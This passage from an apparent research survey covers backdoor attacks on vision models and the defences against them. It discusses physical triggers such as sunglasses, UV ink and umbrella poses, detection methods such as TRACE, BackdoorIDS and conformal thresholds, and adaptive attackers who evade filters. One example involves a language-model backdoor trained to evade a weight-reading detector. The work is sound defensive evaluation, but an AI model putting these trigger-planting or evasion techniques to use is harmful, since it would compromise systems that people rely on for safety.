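The test for false objects works because object detectors use the surroundings as a clue. A model's confidence that it sees a car usually drops when the car seems to be in the sky. Zhang and colleagues found that the model's confidence in a trigger planted to look like a "person" stayed nearly the same against every background. TRACE blends about 30 other backgrounds faintly into the picture, measures how much the model's confidence in each object varies, and treats little variation as suspicious.

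Stop signs also fail this test, because they are so uniform in shape and colour that a clean model recognises them confidently anywhere. TRACE therefore compares each suspiciously steady object with a reference picture of the class the model has assigned to it, and does not flag the object if the two look alike. This way it clears a correctly classified stop sign but still flags a coloured square classified as a person.

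The reliability of stop signs is useful in the other test. TRACE pastes a small stop sign at many positions in the picture and records the model's confidence in it. Near a trigger that makes objects disappear, the confidence drops sharply. When the sign covers the trigger completely, it recovers. The two tests combine into one score,

$$\text{score}(x)=\sigma(V_{\text{sign}})-\sigma(V_{\text{background}}),\qquad \sigma(t)=\frac{1}{1+e^{-t}}$$

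where V_sign measures how unsteady the detections are as the sign moves, and V_background is the smallest variation in confidence among the objects that TRACE has not excused. A high score suggests a trigger.

With the YOLO object detector on everyday scenes, TRACE reached an average AUROC of 0.90 across seven attacks, while an adapted version of STRIP averaged 0.54, barely better than chance. TRACE did worse on the attack most relevant to physical triggers, in which the attacker changes only labels and the backdoor responds to ordinary objects appearing together, such as a person and an umbrella. Its AUROC for that attack ranged from 0.75 to 0.82 on the same scenes, depending on the network. With an AUROC in that range, a defender who wants few false alarms will miss many triggers.

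Zhang and colleagues also tested an attacker who controlled the training and penalised the model for behaving abnormally under TRACE's tests. With the strongest penalty, TRACE's AUROC fell to about 0.6, and the attacks still succeeded 58–73% of the time. A trigger that usually works and that the defence can hardly detect is still a serious threat, although Zhang and colleagues stress how much the attacks' success rate fell.

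### Covering the picture piece by piece

In *BackdoorIDS*, Huang, Li and colleagues (2026) check pictures passing through an encoder, a network that turns each picture into an embedding (a list of numbers) for other models to use. Their defence assumes that when a trigger is present, the encoder responds almost entirely to it and ignores the rest of the picture, an effect they call attention hijacking.

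BackdoorIDS divides the picture into a grid of 16 by 16 squares and covers them one at a time in random order until three-quarters of the picture is covered. The embedding of a clean picture should change gradually. The embedding of a triggered picture should hardly change while the trigger still works, then jump once enough of the trigger is covered and the encoder starts responding to the rest of the picture. BackdoorIDS groups all the embeddings using DBSCAN, a method that links points within a set radius of one another, and flags the picture if they don't form a single group. The radius is the average distance between the first five embeddings, multiplied by a constant.

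BackdoorIDS caught 83–97% of triggered pictures in five tests, all with digital triggers, but also flagged 17–28% of clean ones. In a test on ImageNet, 2,500 of the 50,000 pictures had the trigger. The defence caught about 96% of these and wrongly flagged about 26% of the clean pictures, so only 16% of its alarms were correct, even though one picture in 20 was an attack. A coarser grid of 8 by 8 squares lowered the false positive rate to 7%, but also lowered the share of triggered pictures caught to 86%.

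Image compression also caused detection to fail for one of the two models that Huang and colleagues tested this way, once the JPEG quality setting dropped below 40. Many cameras compress their pictures, so an owner would have to check the defence at the image quality the installed camera produces.

### Sunglasses add a cue and hide a face

All three methods assume that a trigger controls the output more than a legitimate object does. This is reasonable for a coloured square in the corner, which adds a cue and covers almost nothing that matters. But sunglasses also cover the eyes, so they can change the output even if the model has no backdoor.

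Suppose Carol, an honest employee, comes to work in sunglasses, and a clean model mistakes her for Dave because her eyes are hidden. If TRIM erases the sunglasses and the prediction changes to "Carol", it has found a region that controls the prediction, just as it would with a backdoor. Sunglasses caused such mistakes even in the unpoisoned models of Dao and colleagues.

Erasing the sunglasses doesn't reveal Carol's eyes, either. An image generator has to invent them, and the model may then give a third name. The invented eyes might also turn a correct answer into a wrong one, if the model had recognised Carol from the rest of her face or because she wears those sunglasses in her training photographs.

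A better experiment would replace the sunglasses with something that hides the same part of the face but looks different, such as a plain grey bar. If the model still outputs "Dave", the hidden eyes are the more likely cause. If the output changes, the appearance of the sunglasses matters. The result would be hard to interpret if the bar set off the backdoor, which is possible because similar objects often do. Nobody appears to have tried this on photographed triggers.

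Comparing the model's outputs for several people would also help. When sunglasses hide the eyes, a clean model should confuse different people with different colleagues, whereas a backdoored model gives them all the same name. A defender who records the alarms could look for a name that keeps recurring, although no single picture would be conclusive. At a staffed entrance, it is simpler for the guard to ask the person to take off the sunglasses so that the camera can capture their eyes.

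The assumption can also fail because the trigger is too weak. The jeans and similar objects that Wenger and colleagues used as triggers often failed to produce the attacker's label. The rest of the picture evidently still influenced the output, so gradually covering the picture might not produce the sudden jump that BackdoorIDS relies on.

### A guaranteed false alarm rate

Each of these checks can produce a score, and the defender has to decide how high a score should raise an alarm, usually without any triggered pictures to learn from. *A Unified Detection Framework for Inference-Stage Backdoor Defenses* (Xian, Wang and colleagues, 2023) shows how to set this threshold so that the false positive rate has a guaranteed limit. The method builds on conformal prediction, a statistical method that compares ranks instead of making assumptions about the shape of the data.

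Suppose the defender has scored 199 clean pictures, with higher scores being more suspicious, and that a new clean picture arrives from the same source. If the new picture is no different in kind from the others, its score is equally likely to take any of the 200 places in the combined ranking. The defender sets the threshold at the 190th score, counting from the lowest. The new picture sets off a false alarm only if it lands in one of the top ten places, which has a probability of 10/200, or 5%. For n clean scores and a target rate α, the threshold is the k-th lowest score, where

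$$k=\lceil (n+1)(1-\alpha)\rceil$$

This 5% is an average over all the sets of 199 pictures that the defender might have collected. With one particular set, the true rate will usually be somewhere between 2% and 8%. Xian and colleagues offer a stronger guarantee, that the rate stays below α for the defender's own set with a probability of at least 1−δ. To achieve this, they raise the threshold λ until the share of clean scores at or below it, F̂(λ), is

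$$\hat F(\lambda)=1-\alpha+\sqrt{\frac{\log(2/\delta)}{2n}}$$

The square root is a safety margin that shrinks as n grows. With 1,000 clean pictures and both α and δ at 5%, the margin is about 0.043, which moves the threshold to the 993rd score. With only 199 pictures, the margin is larger than α, so the method uses the highest clean score as its threshold.

The guarantee holds for any score, even a useless one. A defence that scored pictures at random would flag 5% of clean pictures, as guaranteed, but also only 5% of triggered ones. Xian and colleagues acknowledge that, without assuming something about the triggered pictures, nobody can prove how many of them a defence will catch. This agrees with Khaddaj and colleagues' argument and Pichler and colleagues' theorem.

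To choose a good score, Xian and colleagues therefore made assumptions. They worked out the best possible rule for normally distributed data, a linear classifier and a trigger that adds the same change to every picture. The rule led them to a practical score that measures how far a picture's activations φ(x) lie from the average μ of the clean pictures:

$$s(x)=(\varphi(x)-\mu)^{\top}M^{-1}(\varphi(x)-\mu)$$

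The matrix M, an adjusted covariance of the clean activations, gives less weight to deviations in directions where clean pictures vary a lot. Across ten attacks, the AUROC was at least 0.92 on CIFAR-10 and ranged from 0.71 to 0.99 on German road signs. The false positive rates matched the theory. All the image triggers were digital. A photograph of someone wearing sunglasses may lie no farther from the average than many clean photographs do.

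The guarantee also requires new clean pictures to come from the same distribution as the 199. If the defender collected those in summer, snow or low winter sun could raise the scores of harmless pictures and so increase the false positive rate. A new camera could do the same. Frames from a single video are also a poor basis for the threshold, because 199 nearly identical frames carry little more information than one.

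The defender can collect new pictures whenever conditions change, but has to be sure that they are clean. If the attacker walks past the camera often enough during collection, pictures containing the trigger will raise the threshold and make later attacks harder to detect.

Even in stable conditions, the promise limits only the average false alarm rate across all pictures, so the rate for some groups of people can be much higher. Suppose 5% of employees wear sunglasses and the defence wrongly flags 60% of them. It can still meet an overall limit of 5% if it wrongly flags no more than about 2% of everyone else. To protect people in sunglasses from frequent false alarms, the defender would need a separate threshold for them, based on clean photographs of people wearing sunglasses.

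### What 5% means for a video camera

A camera that records 30 frames a second produces 108,000 frames an hour. A detector with a false positive rate of 5% would raise 5,400 false alarms an hour. Abdelnaby and Elmahallawy report rates of about 3–6% for TRIM on several harder triggers, which would mean between 3,000 and 7,000 false alarms an hour. BackdoorIDS would raise at least 18,000 at its default settings.

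An entrance that photographs 500 people a day would get 25 false alarms at a 5% false positive rate, and a guard could handle those by looking at each person. A self-driving car can't stop for a check at every alarm. It would need a false positive rate of 1 in 108,000 to have only one false alarm an hour. Setting that threshold by rank requires at least 107,999 clean pictures, which would have to cover every kind of road and weather the car might encounter.

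Many of the 5,400 alarms would come in bursts, because whatever causes a false alarm in one frame is usually still there in the next. An operator might therefore see far fewer separate incidents. The number depends on the scene, and tests on unrelated still pictures can't measure it.

### Comparing frames over time

A system that processes video can check several frames before raising an alarm. *Detection of Adversarial Physical Attacks in Time-Series Image Data* (2023) uses this approach to detect stickers that attackers place on objects to mislead an unpoisoned model. It combines VisionGuard, an existing check for single images, with a majority vote over the sequence.

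Whether a vote helps against backdoors depends on how often the check catches the trigger in a single frame. STRIP, set to a 5% false alarm rate, caught 41% of pictures with the trigger sunglasses. Suppose that it votes over groups of 11 frames and that its errors in different frames are independent, which is optimistic. The table shows the effect of requiring different numbers of alarms.

| Rule | Triggered groups caught | False alarms per hour |
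|---|---|---|
| At least 6 of 11 frames | 27% | fewer than 1 |
| At least 3 of 11 frames | 89% | about 150 |

A majority vote nearly eliminates false alarms here, but it detects the trigger less often than checking a single frame, because most triggered frames pass the check. Requiring only three alarms works much better. In practice, the errors would not be independent. If the lighting hides the sunglasses from the check in one frame, it probably hides them in the next ten too, so checking more frames would help little.

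Some systems look for contradictions between frames instead of counting alarms. *AD²* (2026), for self-driving systems, trains a classifier to recognise when images from successive moments, or from cameras with overlapping views, are inconsistent. The reasoning is that adversarial changes often cause such inconsistencies.

A check that only compares the model's answers across video frames may miss a backdoor trained on varied photographs of a real object. The bandana backdoor of Wenger and colleagues worked on nearly all their video stills, so such a check would get the same wrong name from almost every frame. A second camera doesn't help much either if both cameras feed the same backdoored model and have the bandana in view.

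Comparisons over time are more promising when the trigger appears or disappears during the recording. If a camera follows Bob down a corridor and the system's label for him changes to "Alice" as he puts on the sunglasses, the system should raise an alarm, because he is still the same person. The same applies if the label for a stop sign changes to "speed limit" once the car is close enough for the camera to make out a sticker. But if Bob is already wearing the sunglasses when he comes into view and keeps them on, there is no change in label to detect.

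### Asking a second model or sensor

A defence can also compare the outputs of different models. *Multi-Task Consistency-based Detection of Adversarial Attacks* (2026) runs an object detector and a segmentation model, which outlines each object, on the same camera image and looks for disagreements. An attack that makes the object detector miss a pedestrian might still leave the pedestrian's outline in the segmentation model's output.

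Like the two systems that compare frames, this one is a defence against adversarial attacks on ordinary models. Nobody appears to have published a test of any of the three on a backdoored model. Such a test would matter because this system assumes that the other model doesn't contain the same backdoor. As with reference models, shared training data or a shared pre-trained network can make that assumption false, and two models in one car may well share both.

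Training the second model on separate data would remove the shared backdoor, but the object must also not mislead that model for some other reason. *Transferable Physical-World Adversarial Patches Against Object Detection in Autonomous Driving* (Zhu, Zhou and colleagues, 2026) shows that adversarial patches can degrade object detectors they were not designed for. An ordinary trigger object is less likely to have that effect, but sunglasses hide the eyes from every face-recognition model. Two clean models may therefore disagree about an honest person in sunglasses, causing a false alarm.

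A different kind of sensor is less likely to share the weakness. Lidar, which measures distances with laser pulses, could reveal a car or a pedestrian that a trigger has made invisible to the camera's model. It is much less useful against a false road sign because only the camera can read signs, lane markings and traffic-light colours, as *Multi-Task Consistency-based Detection of Adversarial Attacks* points out. The car could check signs against a stored map instead. A sticker on a stop sign doesn't affect the map, but the map will also contradict the camera whenever road workers put up a temporary sign.

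## Testing with real objects

Researchers have tested most of these defences only on digital triggers or on pictures of objects pasted into image files. To show that a defence works on physical triggers, they need to test it on real objects recorded by a camera. The poisoned examples should also be photographs, since pasted objects can make trigger inversion easier.

The testers also have to confirm that the real object sets off the backdoor. The earrings worn by the ten volunteers mostly failed to, and a defence that passes a model whose backdoor doesn't work has missed little. To measure the false positive rate, the testers need clean models and pictures of the same object in innocent use, such as an employee's own sunglasses. A digital trigger planted in the same way would provide the control that the study of faces lacked. Some of the trigger objects should be of kinds that the developers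 didn't use when choosing the defence's settings.

### The range of triggers

An everyday object looks different from every side, so Liu, Qiao and colleagues (2026), in *DETOUR*, photographed a mug from many angles and pasted the views into training pictures at varied sizes and positions. Across six kinds of attack, the backdoor worked on average 94% of the time with the mug in one corner and 91% of the time with it in positions all over the picture. A backdoor trained with a patch in a single corner did equally well in that corner but averaged only 21% across the picture.

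With the mug, a defence can no longer assume that a trigger has one appearance and one position. Trigger inversion, which searches for a fixed pattern, may still work, because one view of the mug pasted in the same place every time sets off the backdoor on most pictures. The mug is also small, at 50 by 50 pixels in a 640 by 640 picture, or 0.6% of the area. Liu and colleagues pasted it into the test pictures as well, so their results don't yet cover a real mug on a real table.

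In *FIGhost*, Yuan, Xu and colleagues (2025) marked traffic signs with ink that is visible only under ultraviolet light. A defence therefore can't assume that an inspector could find the trigger in the scene before or after the attack. They tested two object detectors and two vision-language models on 104 photographs of signs with the ink lit up, taken from five metres away. The attack succeeded on 94–100% of the photographs in every setting. Beyond 20 metres it worked much less often, because the sign was too small in the picture.

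STRIP lowered the attack's average success rate by only about three percentage points, though that is hard to judge without a false positive rate. The camera records the ink during the attack, so a check on incoming pictures might still work. Comparing frames over time might work better here than against a permanent sticker, because the model's label for the sign should change when the light comes on. *FRBAT* (Wu, Liu and colleagues, 2026) describes a similar trigger for traffic signs and compares it with six digital and seven physical attacks.

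Heat can also be a trigger. At the 2024 CVPR conference, Yin and colleagues reported an attack on object detectors that use infrared cameras. A warm patch may not look unusual to a guard or an ordinary camera, so the defender can't rely on a list of suspicious-looking objects.

The trigger can also be an arrangement of objects. In *CIS-BA*, Zhao, Lang and colleagues (2025) used a person holding an umbrella overhead. The backdoored object detector labels that person a stop sign or fails to report them. The attacker only has to mislabel pictures already in the training set, here 1.5% of them. Zhao and colleagues filmed nine videos to test the attack. In the six with a steady pose, it succeeded in more than 95% of frames, at distances of 1 to 17 metres and in light from indoor lamps to strong sun. In the other three, where the umbrella moved about, average success was 95% to 98%.

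A defence against this attack can't assume that the trigger is a single object or region. Neither people nor umbrellas are suspicious, and a defender who pastes candidate objects into pictures could easily miss the arrangement that triggers the backdoor. Detector Cleanse, a check for object detectors that resembles STRIP, caught 5 of 30 triggered pictures when the attack made the detector mislabel the person and 1 of 30 when it made the detector miss the person. Zhao and colleagues explain that the features Detector Cleanse adds to the picture break up the arrangement, so the model's output varies as it would for a clean picture.

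A trigger that breaks so easily might be detectable by removing it. If a defence erased the umbrella, as TRIM does with each region in turn, the label "person" should come back, but Zhao and colleagues did not test this. They argue from DJANGO's assumptions that the attack evades DJANGO, a trigger-inversion method for object detectors, but give no measurements.

*Phantom* (Huo, Ran and colleagues, 2026) also uses interactions between objects, and exploits the step in which an object detector removes duplicate boxes. They report that the attack works in physical settings and survives existing defences. DistScan examines the predictions before duplicates are removed, so it would be an interesting defence to test against this attack.

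### Counting a successful attack

It is easy to tell whether an attack on an image classifier has worked, because the model assigns one label to each picture. An object detector, however, can assign several labels to the same object. Dunnett, Arablouei and colleagues (2026) found in *BadDet+* that this and other peculiarities had made earlier attacks look more effective than they were.

One such attack, BadDet, makes an object detector give the wrong label. On everyday scenes, it succeeded more than 99% of the time with the Faster R-CNN network, but the model still output the correct label as well for 45% of the objects. Another network, FCOS, did so for 76%. A car whose camera system outputs both "stop" and "speed limit" for the same sign may well stop.

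Studies of disappearance attacks had often relied on mean average precision, an overall score for object detectors that reflects both labels and box positions. An attack called UBA cut this score to below 5 out of 100 on triggered pictures, but only 44% of objects disappeared with Faster R-CNN and 29% with FCOS. Duplicate and misplaced boxes probably accounted for much of the low score.

Dunnett and colleagues also criticise tests in which the trigger always has the same size and position. When they scaled the trigger to the size of each object, as distance would in a real scene, the success rate of one attack on Faster R-CNN fell from 62% to 38%. Training with triggers of random sizes removed the difference. Finally, they object that some attacks depend on a specially collected set of extra objects, or on scenes with enough empty space to insert them.

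Their own protocol puts the trigger on one object at a time and asks two separate questions. For N triggered objects, the attack success rate and the true detection rate are

$$\text{ASR}=\frac1N\sum_{i=1}^{N}\mathbf 1[\text{attacker's label reported for object } i],\qquad \text{TDR}=\frac1N\sum_{i=1}^{N}\mathbf 1[\text{correct label reported for object } i]$$

A reported box counts if the area it shares with the object's true box is at least half of the area the two cover together. The success rate and the true detection rate don't have to add up to 100%. On traffic signs with Faster R-CNN, BadDet had a success rate of 96% and a true detection rate of 86%, so the model must have reported both the attacker's label and the correct one for at least 81% of the signs. For disappearance attacks, Dunnett and colleagues count the share of objects for which the model no longer reports the correct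 label. They repeat the tests with the trigger high on the sign, low on the sign, in both places and in random positions, and then on photographs of signs with a real trigger attached.

A study of a defence also needs both rates. A repair can restore the correct label without removing the false one, and only the success rate would reveal this. A low true detection rate also matters when choosing attacks for a test, because duplicate labels are a clue that a better attack wouldn't leave.

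Dunnett and colleagues then built such an attack, also called BadDet+, for an attacker who controls the training. They argue that this much access is necessary because poisoned data alone rarely made objects disappear. But in their tests on DINO, a newer type of object detector, poisoning the data alone made 94% of signs disappear with digital triggers and 70% with real ones.

### Pasted and photographed triggers

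Testing would be much easier if pasted objects could reliably replace real ones. They seemed to do so in the face-recognition study by Wenger and colleagues, but the evidence for object detectors suggests otherwise. Dunnett and colleagues report that Doan, Nguyen and colleagues (2024) found that backdoors trained with synthetic triggers transferred poorly to real triggers on traffic signs.

The results for BadDet+ show how large the gap can be. Dunnett and colleagues planted the backdoors with a digital blue square. The first number in each cell of the table is for pictures with the square pasted on, and the second is for photographs of signs with a real square. Both are averages over the three fixed arrangements of the trigger.

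| Object detector | Attacker's label reported | Correct label still reported | Sign disappears |
|---|---|---|---|
| FCOS | 96% → 85% | 7% → 44% | 94% → 60% |
| Faster R-CNN | 98% → 90% | 4% → 27% | 95% → 62% |
| DINO | 96% → 82% | 2% → 19% | 98% → 85% |
| YOLOv5 | 92% → 68% | 8% → 31% | 93% → 66% |

The first two columns are for wrong-label attacks and the last is for disappearance attacks. Judged only by how often the model reported the attacker's label, the attack on FCOS lost 11 points. But the model also went back to reporting the correct label for more than a third of the signs. (The same team's study of adversarial fine-tuning found no such loss of attack success with real triggers, but it measured models that they had already repaired.)

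The comparison does not isolate the effect of pasting, because the two sets of pictures come from different datasets. A model trained on one collection of street scenes may do worse on another, and the results table gives clean performance only for the first. The photographs also contain just one kind of trigger. Dunnett and colleagues tried squares in other colours only as digital triggers, and these worked about as well as the blue one.

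Another attack in the same tables helps explain the gap. Doan's team developed Morph, a method that adds images of physical triggers to the training data. With all four networks, Morph's wrong-label attacks succeeded more often on the photographs than on the pasted pictures. With FCOS, for example, the success rate rose from 60% to 77%. The photographs were therefore not harder for every attack, which suggests that the training images matter a good deal. However, Morph was a weaker attack overall, and its disappearance attacks showed no such pattern.

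The results from *FIGhost* fit this explanation. Yuan and colleagues also pasted their triggers into the training pictures, but they used photographs of the ink taken in different conditions, and generated intermediate versions. Their object detectors responded to the real ink at least 96% of the time. In the study of faces, the pasted triggers were likewise pictures of the actual sunglasses and bandana. A flat blue square, by contrast, lacks the shadows, reflections and faded colours of a real sticker.

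Distance and angle probably also contribute. In the study of faces, the camera was presumably close, and sunglasses cover a large part of a face. The blue square was a tenth as wide as the sign's shorter side and never more than 24 pixels across, so on a distant sign it may shrink to a few pixels. *Detector Collapse* (2024) reports that triggers with a fixed pattern became much less effective as the distance and angle changed. When the researchers trained instead with varied basketball pictures from an image generator, a real basketball set off the backdoor.

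So the disagreement may have less to do with faces and object detectors than with the quality and variety of the pasted pictures. One could check this by photographing the same sign with and without a real sticker, and pasting a picture of the sticker onto the photograph without it. Any difference between the model's answers to the real and the pasted sticker would come from the pasting, since the sign, background and camera would be the same.

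A weaker backdoor can be harder to find, because some input checks rely on the trigger dominating the model's output. But if an object detector reports two labels for the same sign, the system could treat that as a warning. Clean models sometimes report two labels as well, so testers would have to measure how often.

### Where the photographs come from

There are few collections of photographs with physical triggers, and most are small.

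| Collection | Task | Trigger | Size |
|---|---|---|---|
| Wenger and colleagues | Face recognition | Seven worn objects | 3,205 photographs of 10 people |
| Yuan and colleagues | Traffic signs | One design in fluorescent ink | 104 triggered photographs |
| Zhao and colleagues | Object detection | A person under an umbrella | 9 videos, 17,100 frames |

Dunnett and colleagues took their photographs from the Physical Traffic Sign Dataset, which Doan's team had created. It shows signs with the trigger high, low or in both places, but not at random positions, so the models trained with random placement could only be tested on those three arrangements. Still, testing an attack on another group's photographs makes it harder to choose conditions that suit the attack.

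Photographs of faces are the hardest to share. Researchers usually protect people's identities by blurring their faces, but here the model has to recognise the face. They need each volunteer's consent, and someone who agrees to one study may not want their photographs published or passed on to other laboratories. Copies are difficult to recall if a volunteer later withdraws. Traffic signs and mugs don't raise this problem, though street photographs may include passers-by and number plates.

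The natural backdoor datasets require no new photography, and other researchers can rebuild them from the public collections. But the objects made rather weak triggers, and nobody controlled the distance, angle or light. The pictures are therefore useful for testing whether a defence works across a wide variety of objects, but less useful for finding out why it fails.

### How many models to test

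If a defence catches the backdoor in all ten models that somebody tests, its true miss rate could still be high. With a miss rate of p, the probability of no misses in n independent tests is (1−p)ⁿ. The largest rate that is still compatible with such a result at 95% confidence is the one that makes this probability 5%:

$$(1-p)^n=0.05\quad\Rightarrow\quad p=1-0.05^{1/n}$$

If a defence detects all 10 backdoored models in a test, its true miss rate could still be as high as about 26%, at 95% confidence. A defence that misses a quarter of all backdoored models would get a perfect score in about one such test out of 18. To show at the same confidence level that the miss rate is no higher than 5%, the researchers would need to test 59 backdoored models without a miss. If the defence misses one of the 10 models, its true miss rate could be as high as about 39%.

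The formula also assumes that the ten models are a random sample of the backdoors the defence is meant to catch. Testing ten models that have the same sunglasses backdoor, but were trained from different random starting weights, gives evidence of how well the defence detects backdoors triggered by that pair of sunglasses and almost none of how well it detects those triggered by hats.

The same mistake is tempting with photographs, since it is much easier to take another picture than to find another object. Two photographs of the same red hat share its colour, its shape and often the wearer and the room. If a defence misses the hat in one, it will probably miss it in the other. Statisticians describe this similarity with a correlation ρ, which is 0 if photographs of the same object are no more alike in their results than photographs of different objects, and 1 if they always give the same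 result. With k objects and m photographs of each, the test is worth roughly as much as

$$n_{\text{eff}}=\frac{km}{1+(m-1)\rho}$$

independent photographs. Take ten objects with 100 photographs each and a correlation of 0.5. The 1,000 photographs are then worth about 20. Taking 1,000 of each object instead would barely help, because the number can never exceed k/ρ, which is 20 in this example.

The problem is worse with video. Zhao and colleagues filmed at 60 frames a second, so their 17,100 frames last less than five minutes. Three of the nine videos test changes of person and umbrella, using two people and two umbrellas. With the YOLOv8 network and the same person, the wrong-label attack succeeded in 99% of frames with the first umbrella and 92% with the second. If the 2,988 triggered frames with the second umbrella were independent, the margin of error would be only about one percentage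 point, but changing the umbrella lowered the success rate by nearly seven points.

The false alarms varied even more. When the person held the umbrella in a position that should not have triggered the backdoor, the model still gave the attacker's label in 11% of frames in the video with the second umbrella, compared with less than 1% in the other two. Zhao and colleagues attribute the odd results to positions close to the boundary between triggering and harmless ones. They may be right, but with only one video for each pair of person and umbrella, we can't separate the effect of the umbrella from the effect of how the person held it. These videos are also not enough to predict how well the attack would work with a third umbrella.

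A better test would therefore use many objects, each with its own backdoored model, and only enough photographs of each to cover the main angles, distances and kinds of light. Raj and colleagues came close, with 50 networks and 50 different accessories, but they added the accessories digitally. The results should also show which objects the defence missed, because an attacker who knows the defence will look for one it misses.

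Doing this entirely with photographs would take a lot of work. Wenger and colleagues took about 380 photographs per object, and at that rate 59 objects would require more than 22,000. Researchers could instead plant most of the backdoors with varied pasted pictures, then photograph perhaps ten of the objects and check whether the defence produces the same results on models trained with the real photographs. Even if all ten results matched, the results could still differ for up to about a quarter of the other objects, so the number of objects to photograph depends on how much uncertainty the researchers will accept.

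## Testing against an attacker who knows the defence

A defence can detect ten out of ten photographed objects and still fail against an adaptive attacker, who knows how the defence works and designs the attack to defeat it. Khaddaj and colleagues explain that such an attack gets past a filter that assumes latent separability by making that assumption false. An attacker can try to break any other defence's assumption in the same way, and testers should measure how hard that is.

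### Knowledge, access and budget

Testers first have to specify the attacker. Carlini, Athalye and colleagues (2019) ask for a statement of the attacker's goals, knowledge and capabilities in *On Evaluating Adversarial Robustness*, a guide to testing defences against adversarial examples, which are inputs altered to fool an unpoisoned model. A backdoor attacker's goal is usually clear, but knowledge and capabilities vary. One attacker may know only that the owner filters the training data, while another knows the exact method and its threshold. An attacker may be able to add photographs, change labels, train the model or edit its weights. Testers also need to state the attacker's limits, including the number of poisoned examples, the photographs the attacker can take, and how odd the trigger can look before somebody notices.

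In general form, the attacker's problem is

$$\max_{a}\;\mathrm{ASR}(a)\quad\text{subject to}\quad \mathrm{CA}(a)\ge c,\quad s(a)\le\tau,\quad \mathrm{cost}(a)\le B$$

Here a stands for everything the attacker can choose, ASR is the attack success rate, and CA is the clean accuracy, which must not fall below the level c that the owner expects. The defence gives the attack a suspicion score s and raises an alarm if s exceeds τ. An adaptive attacker keeps s at or below τ to avoid the alarm, while an ordinary attacker ignores this condition. A defence is useful against an adaptive attacker if meeting the condition lowers the success rate or makes the attack exceed its budget B.

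Whether an attacker can evade a known defence can depend on the attacker's access. Khilar (2026), in *A Backdoor Trigger Is Legible in Fine-Tune Weights*, built a detector for small language models that reads a model's weights and identifies part of the trigger phrase. It succeeded on 14 of 14 ordinary backdoors. When the attacker left the weights the detector reads unchanged, the backdoor was still detected in 12 of 14 models. When the attacker trained the model to keep the detector's score low, the backdoor evaded detection in all eight models, with 100% attack success and no loss of clean accuracy. This second attack requires control of the training, which someone who only contributes data doesn't have. The experiments used text, not physical triggers.

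An attacker who writes the weights directly can hide a backdoor even better. *Undetectable Backdoors in Model Parameters* compares a backdoored model with a clean one whose weights contain random noise. It proves that telling them apart is as hard as a statistical problem called sparse PCA detection, which it assumes no efficient method can solve. This doesn't refute the claims made for a filter meant for contributed photographs. Carlini and colleagues explain that an attack outside a defence's stated conditions is worth knowing about but doesn't disprove the defence's claim.

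### How often researchers test this

Abad and colleagues reviewed 183 defence papers from nine AI and security conferences and found that about 58% considered an adaptive attacker, roughly 55% at AI conferences and 67% at security conferences. Yet they write in their introduction that researchers "almost never" test defences against attackers who know the defence. The 58% is more reliable, since it comes from a paper-by-paper count. The "almost never" claim could still be roughly right if many of the tests were weak, but Abad and colleagues didn't grade the tests' strength.

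More than 73% of the defences were tested on MNIST, a collection of handwritten digits, or on CIFAR-10, and only about 20% on the full ImageNet collection of 1,000 categories. (The 73% figure is from the review's introduction. According to its conclusion, which makes a stronger claim, 73% used only the two small datasets.) Only nine of the 183 papers reported how stealthy the attacks were. Without that measurement, a paper can't show whether an attacker must become more conspicuous to get past its defence.

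Abad and colleagues also ran their own experiments, 2,798 of which finished, using more than 170 days of computing. The results varied by dataset. Metasift, which picks out a clean part of the training data, kept about 71% clean accuracy on ImageNet with attack success below 1%, but its clean accuracy was only about 12% on CIFAR-100, a set of small pictures in 100 categories. NAD, which repairs a trained model, did better on CIFAR-100, where it kept 62–68% clean accuracy, than on ImageNet, where it kept 0.1%.

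The type of network also mattered. On CIFAR-100, a defence called Trap and Replace cut the attack's success rate to about 7% with one convolutional network but only to about 51% with a vision transformer. Abad and colleagues used each defence's default settings, which they acknowledge probably made some defences look worse than they are.

These experiments don't measure how well the defences work against attackers who adapt to them, because every defence faced the same five attacks. All five are digital: a patch, a faint overlay, a slight warping of the picture and two kinds of calculated pixel change. On ImageNet, both attacks with calculated changes worked on fewer than 2% of pictures even without a defence, so a low success rate after a defence is applied doesn't show that the defence worked.

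### How latent separability failed

The best-known adaptive test of a backdoor defence concerns latent separability, the assumption that poisoned and clean examples form distinct groups in a model's activations. By 2022 a family of filters relied on this assumption, and the newest, SPECTRE, had nearly perfect results. In *Revisiting the Assumption of Latent Separability for Backdoor Defenses*, Qi, Xie and colleagues (2022) asked whether an attacker could avoid the separation by changing only the poisoned data, without controlling the training.

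They designed two such attacks, one triggered by a faint overlay and one by patches, and compared them with six older attacks on CIFAR-10. The table shows what share of the examples with the attacker's label each filter removed.

| Filter | Six older attacks | Adaptive overlay | Adaptive patches |
|---|---|---|---|
| SPECTRE | 96–100% | 7% | 0% |
| Spectral Signatures | 54–98% | 13% | 10% |
| SCAn | 0–100% | 0% | 0% |
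| Activation Clustering | 0–100% | 0% | 0% |

The SPECTRE row is the strongest evidence. After SPECTRE filtered the data and the researchers retrained the model, the adaptive attacks still succeeded 69% and 95% of the time. SCAn and Activation Clustering had already missed at least one older attack completely, so their zeros are due less to the new design.

When Qi and colleagues used their knowledge of which examples were poisoned to draw the best boundary between poisoned and clean examples, they still found a difference, though a much smaller one. The filters lacked that knowledge and failed to find the difference. A better filter might succeed, and it remains unclear from the study whether an attacker can ever remove the difference completely by poisoning data alone.

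Later work found that the assumption can fail even when the attack isn't designed to break it. *FLARE* (2024) compared the activations in different layers of a network. With one patch attack, poisoned and clean examples were separate in the shallow and middle layers but less so in the deeper ones. Most earlier filters used only the last hidden layer. With an attack that warps the picture, most layers showed no clear separation.

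BARBIE, a detector for finished models presented in 2025, still relies on latent separability. *Checkerboard* (2026) tested it on 200 clean models and 20 models poisoned with a new digital attack that keeps every label correct. BARBIE flagged 2% of the poisoned models and 7.3% of the clean ones, so a flagged model was more likely to be clean than an unflagged one. According to the paper, the target class didn't stand out because the labels were correct and only a small number of examples were poisoned.

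### One outfit against nine defences

No comparable adaptive test with a photographed trigger seems to exist for backdoors, but a similar test exists for adversarial examples. In *A Single Set of Adversarial Clothes Breaks Multiple Defense Methods in the Physical World*, Zhang, Hu and colleagues (2025) printed patterned shirts and trousers that make an object detector miss the wearer. Two people wore the clothes and turned in circles in front of a camera. The attack succeeded on a frame if the detector did not report a person in the right place with at least moderate confidence.

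The researchers designed several outfits. One targeted an undefended Faster R-CNN detector, and another targeted the same network after adversarial training. A third targeted both of these and a version with FNC, a defence that limits unusually strong internal features, all at once. The table shows how often each outfit worked against five of the ten versions tested.

| Defence | Outfit for no defence | Outfit for adversarial training | Outfit for three versions |
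|---|---|---|---|
| None | 96% | 68% | 96% |
| Adversarial training | 5% | 77% | 65% |
| FNC | 95% | 47% | 98% |
| LGS (dampens abrupt pixel changes) | 28% | 79% | 83% |
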